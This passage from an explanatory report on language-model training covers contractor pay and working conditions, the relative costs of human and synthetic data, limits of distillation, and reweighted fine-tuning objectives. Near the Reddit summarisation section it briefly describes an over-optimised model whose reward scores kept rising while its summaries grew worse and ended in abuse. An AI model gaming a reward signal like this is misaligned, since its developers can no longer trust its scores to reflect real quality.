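Working conditions also affect the quality of the data. Dzieza traces many of the problems to how developers order data. A developer might find that its model is weak in chemistry and buy a batch of tasks from a supplier. Work then stops while the developer tests the effect. The next order may call for slightly different tasks that take longer than the supplier allowed for, and the supplier then cuts pay or shortens the time limit.

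Katya's first project stopped two days after she joined, and Mercor cancelled it within days. A later project was almost identical, but it paid $8 an hour less and also required her to find prompts that made the model fail, with no extra time. Nearly all of the more than 30 workers Dzieza interviewed described similar changes. A Mercor spokesperson replied that contract work can pause or end at any time, and that many complaints came from people who expected a full-time job.

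Cancelling a project also breaks up a group of people who have learned its guidelines. When Mercor ended a video-tagging project for Meta and offered the same work at $16 an hour instead of $21, thousands of contractors found themselves in a new workspace with no team leaders to answer questions. Some asked whether they had to repeat their assessments. A freelance communications expert who worked on a project for a leading AI developer told Bianet, a Turkish news site, that grading criteria kept changing and that team leaders rarely replied to requests for clarification. In these conditions, contractors are likely to interpret the same guideline differently.

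Some of the work is unpaid. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes a trainer paid $15 an hour who spent 12 unpaid hours on training for 36 hours of paid work, so he effectively earned $11.25 an hour. Dagens PS notes frequent complaints on Reddit about unpaid tests that lead to no job. A television producer told Dzieza that he turned off Mercor's time-tracking software while reading instructions, and worked for free when a task exceeded its time limit. Recorded hours then understate how long good work takes, which could lead to even tighter deadlines.

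Tight deadlines also give contractors a reason to use chatbots, which data companies forbid. A retail specialist saw her time limit fall from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. She asked ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot how to make a prompt they could not answer, then used another chatbot to make the result sound more human. She was writing questions, but someone writing demonstrations could do the same, and the developer would then be paying an expert's rate for synthetic data. How often this happens is unknown. Barber and Denain's interviewees said quality control, including keeping contractors from relying on language models, was harder than finding experts. Mercor told The Wall Street Journal that it had caught some contractors using AI, and it requires the tracking software partly to prevent this, but the retail specialist had switched hers off.

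## What a fixed budget buys: demonstrations, comparisons and synthetic data

A developer with a fixed budget can buy demonstrations, comparisons, or computing time for a model that produces both, and the prices differ by a factor of a hundred or more. Two studies from the Georgia Institute of Technology examine how to divide the money. Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, split a budget between SFT and preference training. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, compared human and synthetic data at equal cost. Both studies used small models and ordinary tasks, so their data cost far less than expert answers, which cost about $315 each.

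### What one example costs

Simple labels are the cheapest form of human work. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, reports that people labelled comments for 8.3 cents each, while GPT-5.2 labelled 25,974 comments for $28, about a tenth of a cent each. A comparison usually costs more because the annotator must read two full answers. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a report on a family of reward models, estimates 10 to 70 cents per comparison. Lambert puts the 2026 price of a human comparison at $1 or more, sometimes above $10, and that of a frontier model's judgement at less than a cent.

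| Example | Price from people | Price from a model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate-speech label | $0.083 | $0.001 | *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* |
| Comparison | $0.10–0.70 | not given | *Skywork-Reward-V2* |
| Comparison | $1 to over $10 | under $0.01 | Lambert |
| Comparison | $0.67 | $0.0011 | Raghavendra and colleagues |
| Demonstration | $0.50–1.00 | $0.0023 | Raghavendra and colleagues |
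| Helpfulness comparison, with its answers | $1.30 | $0.0102 | Banerjee and colleagues |
| Summary comparison, with its answers | $1.30 | $0.0194 | Banerjee and colleagues |

Comparisons cost more when the questions are difficult and the answers are long. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators took about seven minutes (419 seconds) to choose between two such answers. That time would cost $3.60 at the average AI trainer's rate of $31 an hour, and about $12 at an expert's rate of $105. On these figures, an expert's comparison costs about a twenty-fifth as much as an expert's demonstration, although comparing two legal briefs would take far longer than seven minutes.

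### Demonstrations or comparisons

Raghavendra and colleagues trained the base models Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, along with smaller versions of each, on four tasks: summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful answers, following precise instructions and solving school mathematics problems. Budgets ranged from 100 to 20,000 examples per task. The researchers used all, three-quarters, half, a quarter or none of each budget for SFT demonstrations and the rest for DPO comparisons. The study took more than 1,000 training runs. In the main experiment, a demonstration and a comparison each counted as one example, so runs with the same budget cost the same only if demonstrations and comparisons have the same price. A later part of the study varied the prices.

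With fewer than 1,000 examples, SFT alone did best. With larger budgets, the best results came from using more comparisons, often three for every demonstration. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples with a quarter used for SFT did as well as 20,000 with three-quarters used for SFT. In mathematics, however, even the best split was only modestly better than SFT alone.

Skipping SFT worked badly. Small models that went straight to DPO hardly improved on any task. Larger ones eventually got better at summarizing and following instructions, but made only modest progress in mathematics. Using a tenth of the budget or less for SFT raised results on GSM8K, a standard set of school mathematics problems, by 15–20%.

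One published example compares the model's answers to a word problem after different kinds of training. A shopper is choosing between a pair of boots and two pairs of heels that together cost $5 less than the boots. One pair of heels costs $33 and the other twice as much, so the boots cost $104. The base model replied "$200" without showing any work. After DPO on 10,000 comparisons, it wrote numbered steps but then kept repeating the same line without reaching an answer. After SFT on 1,000 demonstrations, it laid out the solution properly but subtracted the $5 instead of adding it. After SFT on 1,000 demonstrations followed by DPO on 9,000 comparisons, it got the right answer.

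The researchers checked 50 answers by hand and found the same general pattern. DPO alone encouraged some step-by-step working but did not teach the required format. They attribute this to DPO's penalty for moving away from the model's starting point. A base model often answers a mathematics problem in a word or two, so a full solution is far from what it would normally write. A small number of demonstrations moves the starting point closer to a full solution. Weakening the penalty helped a little, as this explanation predicts. The mathematics comparisons also depended on SFT because their answers came from a Llama model already trained on 1,000 demonstrations.

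For the mathematics data, the team paid OpenAI's GPT-4o $0.0023 per demonstration and $0.0011 per comparison, a ratio of about 2:1. They also cite earlier estimates for human work of $0.50 to $1.00 per demonstration and $0.67 per comparison. They describe this as a ratio between 2:1 and 1:1, though the figures give 1.5:1 to 0.75:1. They recalculated the results for ratios from 10:1 to 1:5. In most cases it was still better to buy some demonstrations first and then mostly comparisons. Spending more of the budget on SFT was better only when the budget was small or demonstrations were much cheaper than comparisons. Expert work, at perhaps 25:1, is outside the range they tested, but the trend suggests it would favour comparisons further.

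A developer doesn't need to find the exact best split. In *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with models of up to 14 billion parameters and looked for every split that scored within 10% of the best. With budgets of 5,000 to 15,000 examples, these splits covered 55–75% of the possible range on most tasks. They generally covered more of it when demonstrations cost up to ten times as much as comparisons. This is compatible with the fourfold saving that Raghavendra and colleagues found, because scores rise slowly once a model has thousands of examples, so a difference of a few per cent in the score can correspond to a large difference in the amount of data.

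### Human or synthetic data

Banerjee and colleagues kept the training method fixed and changed the source of the data. They used three base models (Olmo 3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B) and two tasks (helpfulness and summarising Reddit posts). They trained each model with SFT on the preferred answer from every comparison, then with DPO on the full pairs. They tested both human and synthetic data at budgets of $100, $200, $300, $400 and $1,000, and also tested human data at $13,000.

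The synthetic data came from an SFT-only version of Tülu 3 with 8 billion parameters. For helpfulness examples, it generated conversations in the voices of randomly chosen characters, each ending with two alternative answers. For summary examples, it generated a Reddit-style post and two summaries of it. A larger model, Qwen3 32B, then compared each pair 32 times, and the majority vote determined which answer or summary was labeled better. The total cost was $0.0102 per helpfulness example and $0.0194 per summary example.

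The researchers assumed that human data costs $1.30 per example, so $1,000 buys 769 human examples. The same amount buys about 98,000 synthetic examples for helpfulness or 51,500 for summaries.

At every budget up to $1,000, synthetic data did at least as well as every human source on helpfulness. Most of the improvement came within the first few hundred dollars, and for summaries within the first $100. After that, adding more synthetic data helped little and sometimes made results worse. Olmo's win rate on helpfulness fell from 87.6% to 79.4% at the $1,000 budget, while the share of its answers that stopped mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%.

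Human data improved the models slowly. On helpfulness, the best human source overtook the best synthetic result only at $13,000, and only for Llama and Qwen. On summaries, it never matched the best synthetic result. Llama reached 59% with $13,000 of human data and 72% with at most $1,000 of synthetic data.

Small amounts of human data made Qwen worse at summarising. The share of comparisons it won fell from 41% before fine-tuning to 33% with 76 human examples and 20% with 230. It needed about 6,000 examples, costing $7,800, to recover its original win rate, and 12,000 to reach 53%. The researchers suggest that Qwen already had some skill at summarising, which a small dataset disrupted before there was enough data to improve on it. Olmo and Llama started with win rates near zero, so theirs could not fall much.

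Mixing the two kinds of data did not help either. The team spent $13,000 on mixtures, with 95% to 99% of the money going to human data. Synthetic examples are so cheap that even when 95% of the budget goes to human data, it buys about 9,500 human helpfulness examples and 64,000 synthetic ones. In nearly every case, the mixtures did worse on average than the better of the two pure sources. Llama trained on mixtures scored 52–56% on summaries, below its results with either human or synthetic data alone.

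This test used simple mixing, but people can contribute in other ways. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, people verified fewer than 500,000 comparisons, which the developers used to guide the automatic selection of tens of millions more. The developers credit the human-verified comparisons with most of the improvement, though these made up only a couple of per cent of the data. Adding 12 million unselected comparisons had brought almost no improvement. These results are for reward models, so they may not carry over fully to assistants trained with those models.

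### How far the prices and scores can be trusted

The $1.30 is an estimate of what it would cost to commission similar data today. Banerjee and colleagues derived it from *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) by dividing the reported labour cost, at least $60,000, by the number of examples. Crowdworkers on that project were trying to provoke harmful answers from a model, which is a different job from judging helpful ones. Banerjee and colleagues checked that their conclusions held for prices from $1.00 to $1.60, but the prices in the table above vary much more. At 10 cents each, 10,000 human comparisons would cost $1,000, the same as the largest synthetic budget, and human data would give better results on helpfulness for two of the models. At $10 each, they would cost $100,000. The long answers in the best human dataset make 10 cents unrealistic, so the $1.30 estimate is more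 likely to be too low than too high, which would make human data look better than it should.

The experiment also provides little evidence about answers that people write themselves. In HelpSteer3, the human source that worked best for helpfulness, annotators compared assistants' answers, so they did not write the demonstrations taken from it for SFT. Another source, Stanford Human Preferences, does contain human writing, Reddit comments ranked by score, but models trained on it did worse than the base models. Banerjee and colleagues point out that Reddit scores reflect humour and visibility as well as helpfulness, and that forum comments do not read like an assistant's answers. Neither dataset is a substitute for the demonstrations that OpenAI's contractors wrote specifically for InstructGPT.

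To measure win rates, a language model judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, chose between each trained model's answer and a reference answer from an existing dataset. A model that wrote as well as the references would win about half the time. For summaries, the references came from the same dataset as the human training data, so a score just above 50% means the model had learned to write about as well as its examples. Models trained on synthetic data scored higher because the judge preferred the synthetic summaries to the dataset's own.

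People might have judged differently. The judge was instructed to ignore whether a summary captured the poster's tone or sounded human, which removed one possible advantage of human data. When two of the researchers rated 50 pairs of summaries, they agreed with each other 60% of the time. One agreed with the judge 78% of the time and the other 66%. The judge agreed with people about as often as they agreed with each other, on a task where people often disagree.

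When a small model can write adequate demonstrations, cost is a weak reason to prefer preference training to SFT. Of the $1,068.23 spent on synthetic helpfulness data, $15.56 went to writing the conversations and the rest to judging them. A developer who wanted only demonstrations could have bought about 6,800 for a dollar. Comparisons cost more than demonstrations here, whereas Raghavendra and colleagues paid GPT-4o more for demonstrations. Collecting 32 votes per pair accounts for most of the difference, but even one vote per pair would have cost about twice as much as the writing.

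### Why one teacher sets a ceiling

At 6,800 demonstrations for a dollar, synthetic data might seem to remove the cost problem. The difficulty is that SFT trains the student, the model that learns from these answers, to write like the teacher, the model that produced them. The student's average loss has two parts:

average loss = unpredictability of the teacher + gap between teacher and student

The first part is the entropy of the teacher's answers, which training the student cannot change. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which reaches zero when the student gives every answer, including the wrong ones, the same probability as the teacher does. More examples bring the student closer to the teacher's probabilities but do not change those probabilities. *Residual-as-Teacher* (2026), a study of student–teacher training in general, notes that a student can inherit a teacher's persistent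 errors however much data it has, although a teacher can also smooth out random errors in the original data. Lambert gives a similar rule of thumb for synthetic comparisons, which he calls "low-noise and high-bias".

Developers can improve the training data by keeping only the teacher's better answers, as Banerjee's team did using Qwen3 32B as the filter. The student is then limited by both the quality of the teacher's answers and how well the filter selects among them.

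A student model may also copy a teacher's habits more readily than its skill. In *Learning to Learn from Context*, the AllSpark Team (2026) gave three teachers the same questions about long documents and trained a separate copy of one student on each teacher's answers. Before training, the student solved 13.7% of the tasks in CL-bench, which tests whether a model can apply information from a document it has just read. The student's median reasoning length was then 3,026 tokens.

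| Teacher | Teacher's score | Student's score | Teacher's reasoning (tokens) | Student's reasoning (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 27.0% | 19.7% | 3,764 | 4,109 |
| Qwen3.8 | 23.9% | 22.8% | 7,850 | 7,626 |
| GLM-5.2 | 20.9% | 19.8% | 2,821 | 2,936 |

Every student reasoned at about the same length as its teacher, but the best teacher produced the weakest student. In one task, the model had to play a grumpy neighbour who brushes off personal questions. Kimi K3 reasoned briefly, as usual, and succeeded. Its student also reasoned briefly, but it overlooked the rule about personal questions and failed. *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (2026) proposes separating learning to reason from learning style by having the teacher write the tokens that carry the reasoning and the student write the ones that only reflect style.

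In *When Does Generating More Help?*, Guo, Tong and colleagues (2026) investigated why returns diminish by keeping the teacher and the questions fixed and varying only the number of correct answers per question, from 1 to 32. With DeepSeek-V3.1 as the teacher, Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.3% on university-level mathematics after training on one answer per question, 31.8% with two, 36.7% with 16 and 38.6% with 32. The second answer raised the score by 2.5 percentage points, while the last 16 together raised it by 1.9.

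Their explanation treats ability as a collection of separate skills. Suppose a skill appears in any one answer with probability q. The chance that it has not appeared after r answers is (1 − q)^r. A skill used in half of the answers has only a 3% chance of being absent from five of them. One used in 1% of answers has a 72% chance of being absent from all 32. A skill that the teacher never uses on those questions will not appear however many answers the developer buys. If many skills are rare, accuracy should follow the formula

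accuracy = ceiling − A / r^α

where A and α are positive numbers estimated from the results. Fitted to the results for up to 16 answers, the formula predicted accuracy at 32 answers to within 0.45 percentage points on average. A straight line on a logarithmic scale, which has no ceiling at all, was nearly as accurate, with an error of 0.54 points. The forecasts alone therefore don't prove that there is a ceiling.

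Changing the source provides stronger evidence. Qwen2 7B scored 33.8% in mathematics when trained on 32 answers per question from Qwen2.5 72B, and 42.4% when the answers came from DeepSeek-V3.1. At large budgets, adding new real questions also worked better than collecting more answers to the old ones. Changing how the teacher produced its answers, for example by giving it a persona or selecting the most varied answers, brought no consistent gain. These experiments cover only science and mathematics, but the early levelling-off in Banerjee's results suggests that something similar happens with open-ended answers. All of Banerjee's data came from one small generator and one judge, and the researchers did not test whether a stronger pair would have raised the limit.

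How much synthetic data helps also depends on the student's size. In *Optimsyn* (2026), a model with 8 billion parameters stopped improving on most tests after 25,000 to 30,000 synthetic examples, while one with 14 billion did best overall with 40,000. Besides reducing accuracy, relying on a few teachers makes the student's answers less varied and, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), exaggerates the social biases it picks up from its teacher.

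Reinforcement learning can make a student model better than its teacher, because it rewards good answers that the teacher would not have written. None of the AllSpark Team's students beat its teacher on CL-bench after SFT. When the team added reinforcement learning with rubrics, the students of GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8 scored 24.5% and 24.6%, above both teachers. Reinforcement learning without SFT reached only 16.9%, so training on the teachers' answers first still helped.

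Synthetic demonstrations are therefore most useful to developers who can cheaply copy a model better than their own. The developer of the best model has no stronger model to buy answers from.

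## Summarising Reddit posts: what likelihood training rewards

Cheaper demonstrations do not help if the fault lies in how a model learns from them. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues gave an early and full statement of this problem for language models in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the OpenAI study of Reddit summaries whose method InstructGPT later adopted. They argued that a model can become good at predicting human-written text without writing well, and gave three reasons. Likelihood training does not distinguish important errors, such as inventing a fact, from unimportant ones, such as choosing a different synonym. The model must also give some probability to every demonstration, including the bad ones. Finally, it learns to continue text that people wrote but later has to continue its own. Their experiment compared SFT with RLHF as a whole and did not test the three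 reasons separately.

### The experiment

Reddit users often attach a short summary to a long post, under the heading "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read). Stiennon and colleagues started with about 3 million such posts and kept 123,169 whose summaries were 24 to 48 tokens long. About two-thirds of the posts were about relationships. The researchers used these summaries as demonstrations to fine-tune GPT-3-style models, mainly with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters.

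Contractors then compared pairs of summaries and chose the better one, producing 64,832 comparisons. According to OpenAI's announcement of the study, there were about 80 contractors, who were paid by the hour. The researchers used the comparisons to train the SFT model further with RLHF, as OpenAI later did for InstructGPT.

Contractors compared each model's summaries with the ones Reddit users had written. They preferred the summaries from the RLHF model with 1.3 billion parameters 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an SFT-only model about ten times larger. For the RLHF model with 6.7 billion parameters, the figure was 70%.

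Some of this advantage came from length. The contractors tended to prefer longer summaries, and the RLHF models learned to write summaries close to the 48-token limit. Adjusting for length lowered the larger RLHF model's score from 70% to 65%. Length explained about a third of the gap between RLHF and SFT at 6.7 billion parameters.

The two models also learned from different data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training objective. The SFT model learned from summaries that Reddit users had attached to their own posts, where readers could also see the full text. The RLHF model also learned from thousands of hours of work by contractors, whom the researchers had trained to judge how well a summary served someone who could not see the post. In a fairer test, contractors would have been paid to spend the same number of hours writing summaries for SFT. Stiennon and colleagues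 acknowledge this limitation but considered such a test too expensive.

### Equal penalties for unequal mistakes

In one of the published examples, a nervous 20-year-old asks for tips before a first date at the beach. Suppose the demonstration says "going to the beach", and the model gives "beach" a probability of 0.6 after "going to the". The loss on that word is −log 0.6, or 0.51. It is the same whether the remaining 0.4 goes to "seaside", which would be fine, or to "cinema", which would be false.

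Over many examples, though, the loss differs between the two cases. Suppose that in similar posts people write "beach" 60% of the time, "seaside" 40% of the time and "cinema" never. A model that matches these frequencies has an average loss of 0.67. One that gives "beach" 0.6, "seaside" 0.01 and "cinema" 0.39 has an average loss of 2.15, because its loss is very high whenever the writer chose "seaside". A model can therefore learn from the loss which alternatives are acceptable, provided that the training set contains enough comparable sentences. Comparable sentences are hardest to find for long or specialised answers, where almost every sentence is new.

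Even with plenty of data, the loss does not reflect how much each mistake matters to a reader. Suppose one model matches the writers perfectly except that it gives 1% probability to the false word "cinema". Its average loss is 0.01 above the best possible. Another model never writes anything false but uses "beach" and "seaside" equally often, instead of 60% and 40% of the time. Its loss is 0.02 above the best possible. Likelihood training therefore penalises the harmless error in word frequency twice as heavily as the occasional falsehood. A perfect model would make neither mistake, but real models always make some, and likelihood training does little to remove the serious ones first.

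Stiennon and colleagues also tested whether likelihood predicts which of two summaries people prefer. On pairs written by a small SFT model, contractors preferred the summary with the higher likelihood about 59% of the time. A reward model of the same size agreed with the contractors 66% of the time, and the contractors agreed with each other 69% of the time. On pairs written by RLHF models, likelihood did no better than chance, while the reward models predicted the preferred summary 62% of the time. Using a larger SFT model to calculate the likelihood did not reliably help.

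Length is probably part of the reason. Every additional token lowers a summary's probability, and the longer summary in a pair was the more likely one only 29% of the time, although people tended to prefer longer summaries. The test also used likelihood to judge finished summaries, which is different from using it to train a model. Its result agrees with the later InstructGPT finding that the likelihood of held-out demonstrations poorly predicted which model people would prefer.

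### Copying weak summaries

If 10% of the demonstrations for some kind of post are poor, the model with the lowest possible loss also writes poor summaries of such posts 10% of the time. As the calculation above showed, that model matches the frequencies in the data.

Developers can reduce the effect by always taking the most probable next token when generating text, instead of drawing one at random. Stiennon and colleagues did this for every model in their final evaluation because it gave better summaries. Taking the most probable token tends to remove rare faults but not common ones, and mediocre summaries were common in the Reddit data. Contractors gave full marks for overall quality to 23% of the summaries by Reddit users, 20% of those by the SFT model with 6.7 billion parameters, and 45% of those by the RLHF model of the same size. SFT had almost fully succeeded at imitating the demonstrations,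 but their quality was low.

News articles had a similar problem. In a widely used dataset of CNN and Daily Mail stories, the reference summaries are the "highlights" that appeared beside each story. Contractors rated these below the story's first three sentences used as a summary. The researchers examined 20 cases in which the contractors strongly preferred the first three sentences. In 13 of them the highlights left out a key point, and in 10 they contained information that was not in the article. A model trained on highlights like these would learn to add facts that are not in the source, and scoring its predictions differently would not remove the unsupported facts from the training data.

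The obvious remedy is better demonstrations, since likelihood training copies good answers as faithfully as bad ones. A NeurIPS reviewer of *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020) remarked that reference summaries are usually noisy, which makes them a weak baseline for RLHF. OpenAI also acknowledged in its announcement that the references were not of the highest possible quality.

Filtering can also help. Stiennon and colleagues had the SFT model write many summaries of each post and kept the one with the highest reward model score. Contractors found these about as good as summaries from an RLHF model with the same average score. The SFT model could therefore already write summaries of that quality, but not reliably. A developer could use the selected summaries as demonstrations for another round of SFT, much as OpenAI later trained models on outputs that labellers had rated 7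 out of 7. The model would still learn by likelihood training, but on data improved by the comparisons.

Training on a reward can also make summaries worse. When the researchers optimised a model for the reward with too little constraint, contractors liked its summaries less and less while the predicted scores kept rising. One post asked whether 28 was too old to take up gymnastics. The over-trained model's summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons" and ended in abuse. An SFT model is unlikely to write anything so strange, because it copies ordinary Reddit users.

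### Writing from its own words

Exposure bias is any harm that comes from training a model to continue a demonstration's words (teacher forcing) when it must later continue its own.

Suppose the model has a 1% chance of making an error at each token and never recovers from one. Its chance of writing 200 tokens without an error is 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13%. For 1,000 tokens, it is about 0.004%. Today's assistants routinely write coherent answers much longer than that, so at least one assumption must be too pessimistic.

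The weakest assumption is that the model never recovers. If it has a 20% chance of recovering at each token after an error, a bad passage lasts five tokens on average. The share of tokens in such passages then levels off at 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.20), or just under 5%, however long the answer is. Another assumption is that every departure from the demonstration is an error, although many are only different wording.

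*Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) tested whether models recover from their own errors. The researchers trained a language model on Wikipedia articles and had it continue real text, text it had written itself, real text with the words shuffled, and random words. The continuations were almost equally good after real text and after the model's own text, although they should have been much worse after its own if errors accumulate. On one standard measure of overlap with real text, the ratio between the two scores stayed between 0.998 and 1.003 for openings of 20 to 60 tokens, with no upward trend. Even shuffling the words in the opening made the score only 6–10% worse.

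Their examples also show a limit of this result, because a measure of word overlap would not reveal whether false statements lead to more false statements. When the model continued a long opening it had written about an air force officer, it had him flying Japanese Zero fighters "in large numbers" just after the war, which is fluent English but almost certainly false. When it continued the real text, it had a squadron recently back from service in France in February 1942, well after British forces had left. The model invented things after both openings, so its own earlier words were not the main cause.

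Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, found the opposite, that errors do accumulate and lead to poor text, including repetition, incoherence and invented facts. They also analysed why perplexity, a standard measure calculated from the loss, does not detect the problem. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next word of human-written text, so it does not directly measure what happens after the model's own mistakes.

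Both studies used models that are small or old by present standards and had not been trained as assistants. Larger models visibly recover from some kinds of error. DeepSeek-R1, for instance, can detect and correct mistakes in its reasoning. But R1 learned this behaviour through reinforcement learning on its own answers, so it is not evidence that ordinary SFT is enough. SFT can also teach the behaviour if the demonstrations contain mistakes followed by corrections, as some of R1's reasoning does.

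The Reddit summaries were too short to settle the question. Even with a 1% chance of error at each token and no recovery, a 48-token summary would be free of errors 62% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues expected human feedback to matter more for long texts, where more errors can accumulate.

### The same demonstrations with a similarity reward

A more direct test of the objective would keep the demonstrations and change how the model learns from them. Stiennon and colleagues came close to this when they chose among a model's summaries using ROUGE, a score that counts words shared with the reference summary. Quality peaked early, and at a much lower level than when they used the reward model. Like the SFT loss, ROUGE has the fault of counting a synonym as a miss.

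In *RLSR*, Wang, Wong and Belkin (2025) used a measure that depends more on meaning. Their method, reinforcement learning with supervised reward, has the model write eight answers to each prompt. A second model turns each answer and the demonstration into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The reward is the cosine similarity between the answer's embedding and the demonstration's, which is highest when they point in the same direction. An answer in different words can therefore receive a high reward, and the model continues its own text during training. This should reduce both the equal penalties and exposure bias. Weak demonstrations remain a problem because the demonstration still defines what a good answer is.

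The researchers used 100,000 examples from each of two instruction datasets and three base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. On AlpacaEval, in which a language model judges answers to open-ended requests, one of the Qwen models won 21.01% of comparisons after SFT, 26.34% after RLSR, and 30.73% after SFT followed by RLSR. With the smaller of two embedding models, RLSR also beat SFT on 9 to 16 of 18 standard benchmarks, depending on the base model and dataset.

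On some of these benchmarks, RLSR scored higher because SFT had made the base model worse. In one experiment, a Qwen model solved 81.5% of school mathematics problems before any fine-tuning, 73.5% after SFT and 83.2% after RLSR. On a programming test, however, SFT raised the score from 56.7% to 65.2%, while RLSR left it unchanged. RLSR seems to change the model less than SFT does, which can be an advantage or a drawback. The researchers also used learning rates ten to thirty times higher for SFT than for RLSR. Learning rates for the two methods are not directly comparable, but the larger steps may account for some of the damage. RLSR also needs more computing, because the model has to write eight answers for every demonstration.

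A similarity score may also fail to separate serious mistakes from minor ones. Two summaries that differ only in the word "not" can have similar embeddings, even though one of them is false. The AlpacaEval results show that the method improved answers overall, but they don't show that it taught the model to avoid the most serious errors.

### Giving unlikely words less weight

Another approach needs fewer resources and leaves SFT almost as it is, but changes how much each token counts. In ordinary SFT, each token in a demonstration affects the model in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model currently gives that token, so the least expected tokens change the model most. A token with a probability of 0.01 has nearly ten times the effect of one with a probability of 0.9.

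In *On the Generalization of SFT*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) proposed Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), which multiplies each token's loss by p and takes one line of code. The strength becomes p(1 − p), or about 0.01 for the unlikely token and 0.09 for the likely one. They start from the equivalence between SFT and reinforcement learning with a reward of 1/p. Multiplying by p cancels the 1/p, so unlikely demonstrations no longer produce very large updates.

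They trained five models on 100,000 worked solutions to mathematics problems and averaged the results over five tests.

| Model | Base model | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.19% | 3.24% | 4.65% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.00% | 6.33% | 11.02% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 2.64% | 9.82% | 18.15% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 15.92% | 18.01% | 31.58% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 21.25% | 23.62% | 37.15% |

Each comparison used the same demonstrations, so these results are evidence that the training objective was part of the problem. For the two Qwen models, ordinary SFT achieved only a small part of the improvement possible with the same solutions.

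In *ProFit*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Pro divide the tokens of example answers into those essential to the reasoning and those that a writer could replace, then measured the probability a Qwen model assigned to each. The essential tokens mostly had high probabilities, and most low-probability tokens were replaceable. This supports Stiennon's complaint about synonyms, because it means that much of SFT's training goes toward matching wording. ProFit therefore ignores tokens whose probability is below a threshold.

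With 2,000 training examples, ProFit raised the average score of Qwen3 4B on five tests from 41.39% to 52.33%. More than half of the difference came from one set of school mathematics problems, on which SFT had cut the base model's score from 82.50% to 55.43%. For Llama 3.1 8B, ProFit raised the average only from 26.70% to 27.04%, while DFT lowered it to 22.38%. Training on three example answers to each question instead of one, which should also make the model less dependent on particular wording, improved scores only sporadically. On a set of hard science questions, the score fell from 34.1% to 33.5%.

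An unlikely word may also be something the model needs to learn. In *Beyond Log Likelihood*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary SFT with an objective essentially equivalent to DFT. They tested both on subjects that base models know well, moderately and hardly at all. The least familiar task used puzzles built from figfonts, in which keyboard characters form large letters.

| Task and base model | Average probability of the training tokens | SFT | DFT-type objective |
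|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 0.81 | 22.67% | 36.51% |
| Medicine, Llama 3.1 8B | about 0.50 | 47.23% | 45.89% |
| Figfont puzzles, Qwen2.5 7B | about 0.01 | 35.20% | 0% |

The formula for DFT explains the zero. It multiplies by p, so when the model gives the right tokens a probability of about 0.01, it can learn only about a hundredth as much from them. Ordinary SFT teaches new material because it concentrates on unexpected words. In mathematics, however, training on only the 10% of tokens that the base model already found most likely did better than ordinary SFT on all of them. There, the demonstrations were probably bringing out an existing ability more than teaching a new one.

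The same study tested general instruction data, which is closer to what assistants are trained on. Ordinary SFT gave the better model at 3 billion parameters, but the DFT-type objective became more effective as model size increased to 14 billion. The standard loss therefore becomes harder to justify as base models improve, except in subjects their pretraining hardly covered.

### What the new losses favour

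Reweighting also changes which model counts as the best fit. DFT in effect raises the average probability of the demonstrations' tokens, where SFT raises the average logarithm of that probability. Suppose again that 60% of writers choose "beach" and 40% "seaside", and that the model gives "beach" a probability of q and "seaside" the rest. The average probability of the writers' word is

0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

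which is highest when q is 1. The best model under SFT would use "seaside" 40% of the time, whereas the best model under DFT would always write "beach". By the same reasoning, DFT discourages a bad habit found in only 10% of the demonstrations, which partly answers the complaint about weak examples. But it discourages an unusual and good choice of words just as much.

*Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning* (2026) attributes this effect to DFT's weights changing along with the model, which progressively sharpens the model towards its likeliest outputs. The paper's proposed method uses guidance from a frozen copy of the initial model that has access to extra information, and it outperformed ordinary SFT and other reweighting methods in most mathematics and programming tests. Sharpening does little harm in those subjects, where one correct answer is enough, but it could do much more in tasks with many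 good answers.

None of these weights directly measures whether a word is true or important. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT*, point out that an unlikely word in a demonstration may carry useful information that the model lacks, or may conflict with a good alternative to which the model gives a higher probability. Ordinary SFT makes its largest corrections in both cases, and a method based only on p reduces the corrections in both.

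Their own method, SCALE, first carries out ordinary SFT and freezes the result. It then learns how strongly to apply each part of what the model learned, and can weaken, exaggerate or reverse it. It sets these strengths to reduce the model's uncertainty about the next word. On mathematics, SCALE scored 1.9 to 6.1 percentage points higher than DFT across three Qwen models. The researchers acknowledge that low uncertainty doesn't guarantee a correct answer. The method therefore works only where the changes that reduce uncertainty also improve the answer.

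Another approach is to keep the loss and change the data. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) found that ordinary SFT generalised well to new tasks when the training set had varied prompts and demonstrations that included step-by-step reasoning. The reweighting studies compared objectives on fixed datasets, so they cannot show how much of reweighting's advantage would remain with better data. Only 23% of the demonstrations in the Reddit experiment earned full marks, so changing the data would have been the natural first step there.

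## Story writing through the training stages of Olmo 3

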